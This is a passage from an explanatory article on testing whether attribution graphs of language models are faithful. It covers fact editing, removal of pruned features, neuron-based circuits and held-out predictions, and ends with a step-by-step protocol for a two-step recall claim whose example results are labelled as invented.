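They then tested the flagged features in the unedited model. Activating the features that had appeared should push the model towards "Rome", and suppressing those that had disappeared should push it away from "Paris". For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of features chosen by their influence in a single graph. The table gives the typical change in the answer's score over 24 edits, using the top 5% of features.

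| Intervention | Features flagged by the edit | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the new fact, all changes | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Adding the new fact, filtered list | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppressing the old fact, all changes | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppressing the old fact, filtered list | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing two graphs was clearly better for finding features that add the new fact. It gave no reliable advantage for suppressing the old fact, and did worse with the filtered list. Both columns use the strength and range of layers that worked best, with changes of up to eight times a feature's activity. The comparison is fair, but the numbers don't measure what the features normally contribute.

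Known changes to a prompt can produce a similar asymmetry. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested methods simpler than attribution graphs on sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the methods identified the features that had changed with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, barely better than chance. Attribution graphs may share this weakness, since a feature that is no longer active has no outgoing arrows.

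An edited model is still an imperfect check on a graph, because MEMIT may not store a fact the way ordinary training does. A graph could be right about the edit but wrong about how Gemma originally computed the tower's location.

### Removing parts that should not matter

If a pruned graph is right, the model shouldn't need the features that pruning left out. Researchers can test this by removing them from the original model, but removing them all at once can hide a mistake.

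Suppose "Austin" leads the next-best answer by 2.5, and pruning left out 20 features. Ten of them each add 0.3 to that lead, and the other ten each subtract 0.3.

| Features removed | Change in the lead |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0 |
| A random half | Typically about 0.7 up or down |
| The ten that support "Austin" | −3, so the answer changes |

Removing all 20 at once checks only one of about a million possible combinations, and in this one the effects cancel exactly. Pruning by influence keeps large opposite effects in the graph, but many small ones can still cancel.

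Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built the stricter test into the training of a new kind of dictionary. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, divides the model's own weights instead of imitating its layers. It splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces that add up to the original, apart from a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a number m:

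importance ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. The output has to stay close to the original model's for every combination of values the method picks. The method picks some combinations at random and uses an adversary to find others that change the output as much as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 at each token. Shrinking the unimportant pieces at random raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The decomposition was trained for the adversarial test, but it failed when the adversary searched for long enough. The difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 search steps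 and 25.3 after 160.

Nobody knows how robust a correct explanation should be. In the example with 20 features, each one is minor, and only an adversary would remove exactly the ten that support "Austin". Making the adversary choose the same parts for a whole batch of prompts helps, because it then can't exploit the quirks of a single prompt. If random removals change the answer, pruning has clearly left out something important, but a failure that only a long adversarial search can find is harder to interpret.

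The test also misses some mistakes. If either of two paths is enough to produce the answer, a graph that shows only one will pass, because the model still gives the same answer when the other is removed. And the test checks only whether the omitted parts matter, not whether the remaining features have the right labels or the arrows between them are correct.

This approach takes its pieces from the model's own weights, so it avoids one way a transcoder can go wrong. It also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods for the same objectives, although the transcoders then tended to do well only on the objective they were trained for.

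### Drawing the circuit in other units

If an attribution graph shows steps the model really takes, the same steps should also appear in a graph built from other units. Neurons are the obvious alternative, but for some time they seemed impractical because so many were needed. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, about 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of Pythia-70M's ability to match verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

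*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons used the wrong units, taking the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of the activity of the neurons inside it. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to neuron activity made the circuits for this task about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's importance, around 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

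The researchers then asked a version of the same model about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched the earlier graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, turning down a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

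This is encouraging because the neuron graph didn't use a transcoder. But the researchers knew which six groups they were looking for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The two graphs also describe different models, so the result supports two-step recall in general more than it supports the details of Haiku's graph. Comparing a neuron graph with a transcoder graph for the same model and prompt would be a better test.

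A program can make part of this choice. *ADAG* (2026), by the same group of researchers, groups neurons by which words in the prompt affect them and which answers they promote, then has a language model write the labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives the feature descriptions directly to a language model, for both transcoder and neuron graphs. Its pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, but such a group is not evidence of a causal step until someone intervenes on it.

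Agreement between methods can also come from shared assumptions. Arora and colleagues freeze attention and normalisation, as transcoder graphs do, so both kinds of graph would miss the same influence on attention. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the measured size of each feature's effect were at most 0.28, and none reliably predicted the effect's direction. This gap may arise partly because the attribution methods explained a separate sentiment classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

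### Predicting new cases in advance

If a graph for one prompt suggests a general rule, researchers can test the rule on prompts they didn't use to find it. They should write down their predictions first, because afterwards they could adjust a loose explanation to fit almost any result. Yavuz did this with the groups of 12 neurons, fixing the definitions and decision rules before each step and listing every later change. The MIB benchmark goes further by scoring submissions on prompts that the submitters never see.

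The best new prompts are those for which rival explanations predict different answers. The circuits for pronouns had learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender, and only sentences about two people of the same gender exposed the mistake. For the question about Dallas, a researcher could start the prompt with "Suppose Dallas were in California". A model that first works out the state should tend towards Sacramento, while one that relies on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should tend towards Austin.

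Correct answers on new prompts can't separate two mechanisms that always give the same output. A graph's predictions should therefore also cover the model's internal activity and its response to interventions. Hanna and Ameisen checked both in their study of planning in the Qwen-3 models. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the study, they counted a model as planning a word only if it represented the word before writing it and that representation affected what it wrote.

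### A protocol for a two-step claim

A model might complete "The currency of the country containing Kyoto is the" with "yen". If an attribution graph shows a path from "Kyoto" to "Japan" to "yen", a researcher might claim that the model works out the country and uses it to find the currency. The main rival explanation is that the model has memorised a link between Kyoto and yen, and represents Japan without using it to produce the answer.

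The researcher first collects 200 cities for which the model knows the country, knows that country's currency and answers the combined question correctly. This excludes many questions. In Yavuz's experiments, small models knew nearly all the separate facts but could combine them in only about half of the cases. The researcher uses 100 cities to develop the method, fixes every setting, writes down the predictions and then runs the tests on the other 100:

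1. **Planted networks.** Train 20 small transformers on invented cities, half built to go through the country and half built to look up the currency directly. Someone who doesn't know which is which has to sort them by their graphs.
2. **Shuffled labels.** Exchange feature descriptions among the nodes of each real graph, and count how often an automatic method still finds a path through the right country.
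3. **Other units.** Draw the graphs again with a retrained transcoder and with neurons, and repeat the main intervention with each.
4. **The main intervention.** Take the "Poland" features from "The capital of the country containing Kraków is", and put them in place of the "Japan" features at their normal strength. The model should answer "zloty". If it answers "Warsaw", the features carried an answer rather than a country.
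5. **A matched control.** Make the same swap with features from a question about Osaka. The answer should remain "yen".
6. **Omitted parts.** Remove random halves of the features that pruning left out, and then let an adversary choose one set for all the prompts.
7. **An edited fact.** Change the model's weights so that it gives Japan's currency as the zloty, and ask about Kyoto again.

The results below are invented, and the cutoffs would be for the researcher to justify in advance.

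| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against the claim or the method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted networks | 19 of 20 sorted correctly | 11 of 20 |
| Path found, real and shuffled labels | 95% and 10% | 95% and 80% |
| Main swap with other units | Works for 70 of 100 cities or more | Works only with the first transcoder |
| Main swap | New country's currency for 80 of 100 | Old currency remains for 90 of 100 |
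| Matched control | Answer unchanged for 97 of 100 | Answer lost for 40 of 100 |
| Random removals | Answer survives 95% of the time | Answer survives half the time |
| Edited fact | Kyoto's currency becomes the zloty | Little either way |

The tests shouldn't count equally. If the researcher can't sort the planted networks, or finds the right path almost as often with shuffled labels, the graph is not good evidence, but the claim about Kyoto could still be true. We learn little from a failed edit because MEMIT writes a fact at the position of its subject. The edit may not take effect when the prompt doesn't contain the word "Japan" and the model has to infer the country.

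The main swap tests the claim most directly, and the researcher should run it in both the local replacement model and the original. If the replacement model switches to "zloty" for 90 cities and the original still outputs "yen" for 90, with the matched control unchanged in both, the claim has failed. The most likely explanation is that the transcoder learned to detect a "Japan" signal that the original's later layers don't use. If both models switch for about 80 cities, the "Japan" features do help to select the currency. With 100 independent cities, the margin of error on that result would be about eight percentage points, or wider if many of the cities came from the same few countries.

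The researcher could then set the "Japan" features to their average over other countries without inserting a replacement. If the model still answers "yen" for 60 of the 100 cities, it probably has a second route to the answer, such as a memorised link between the city and the currency. The graph would be right that the model uses the country, but wrong if it showed no other route.
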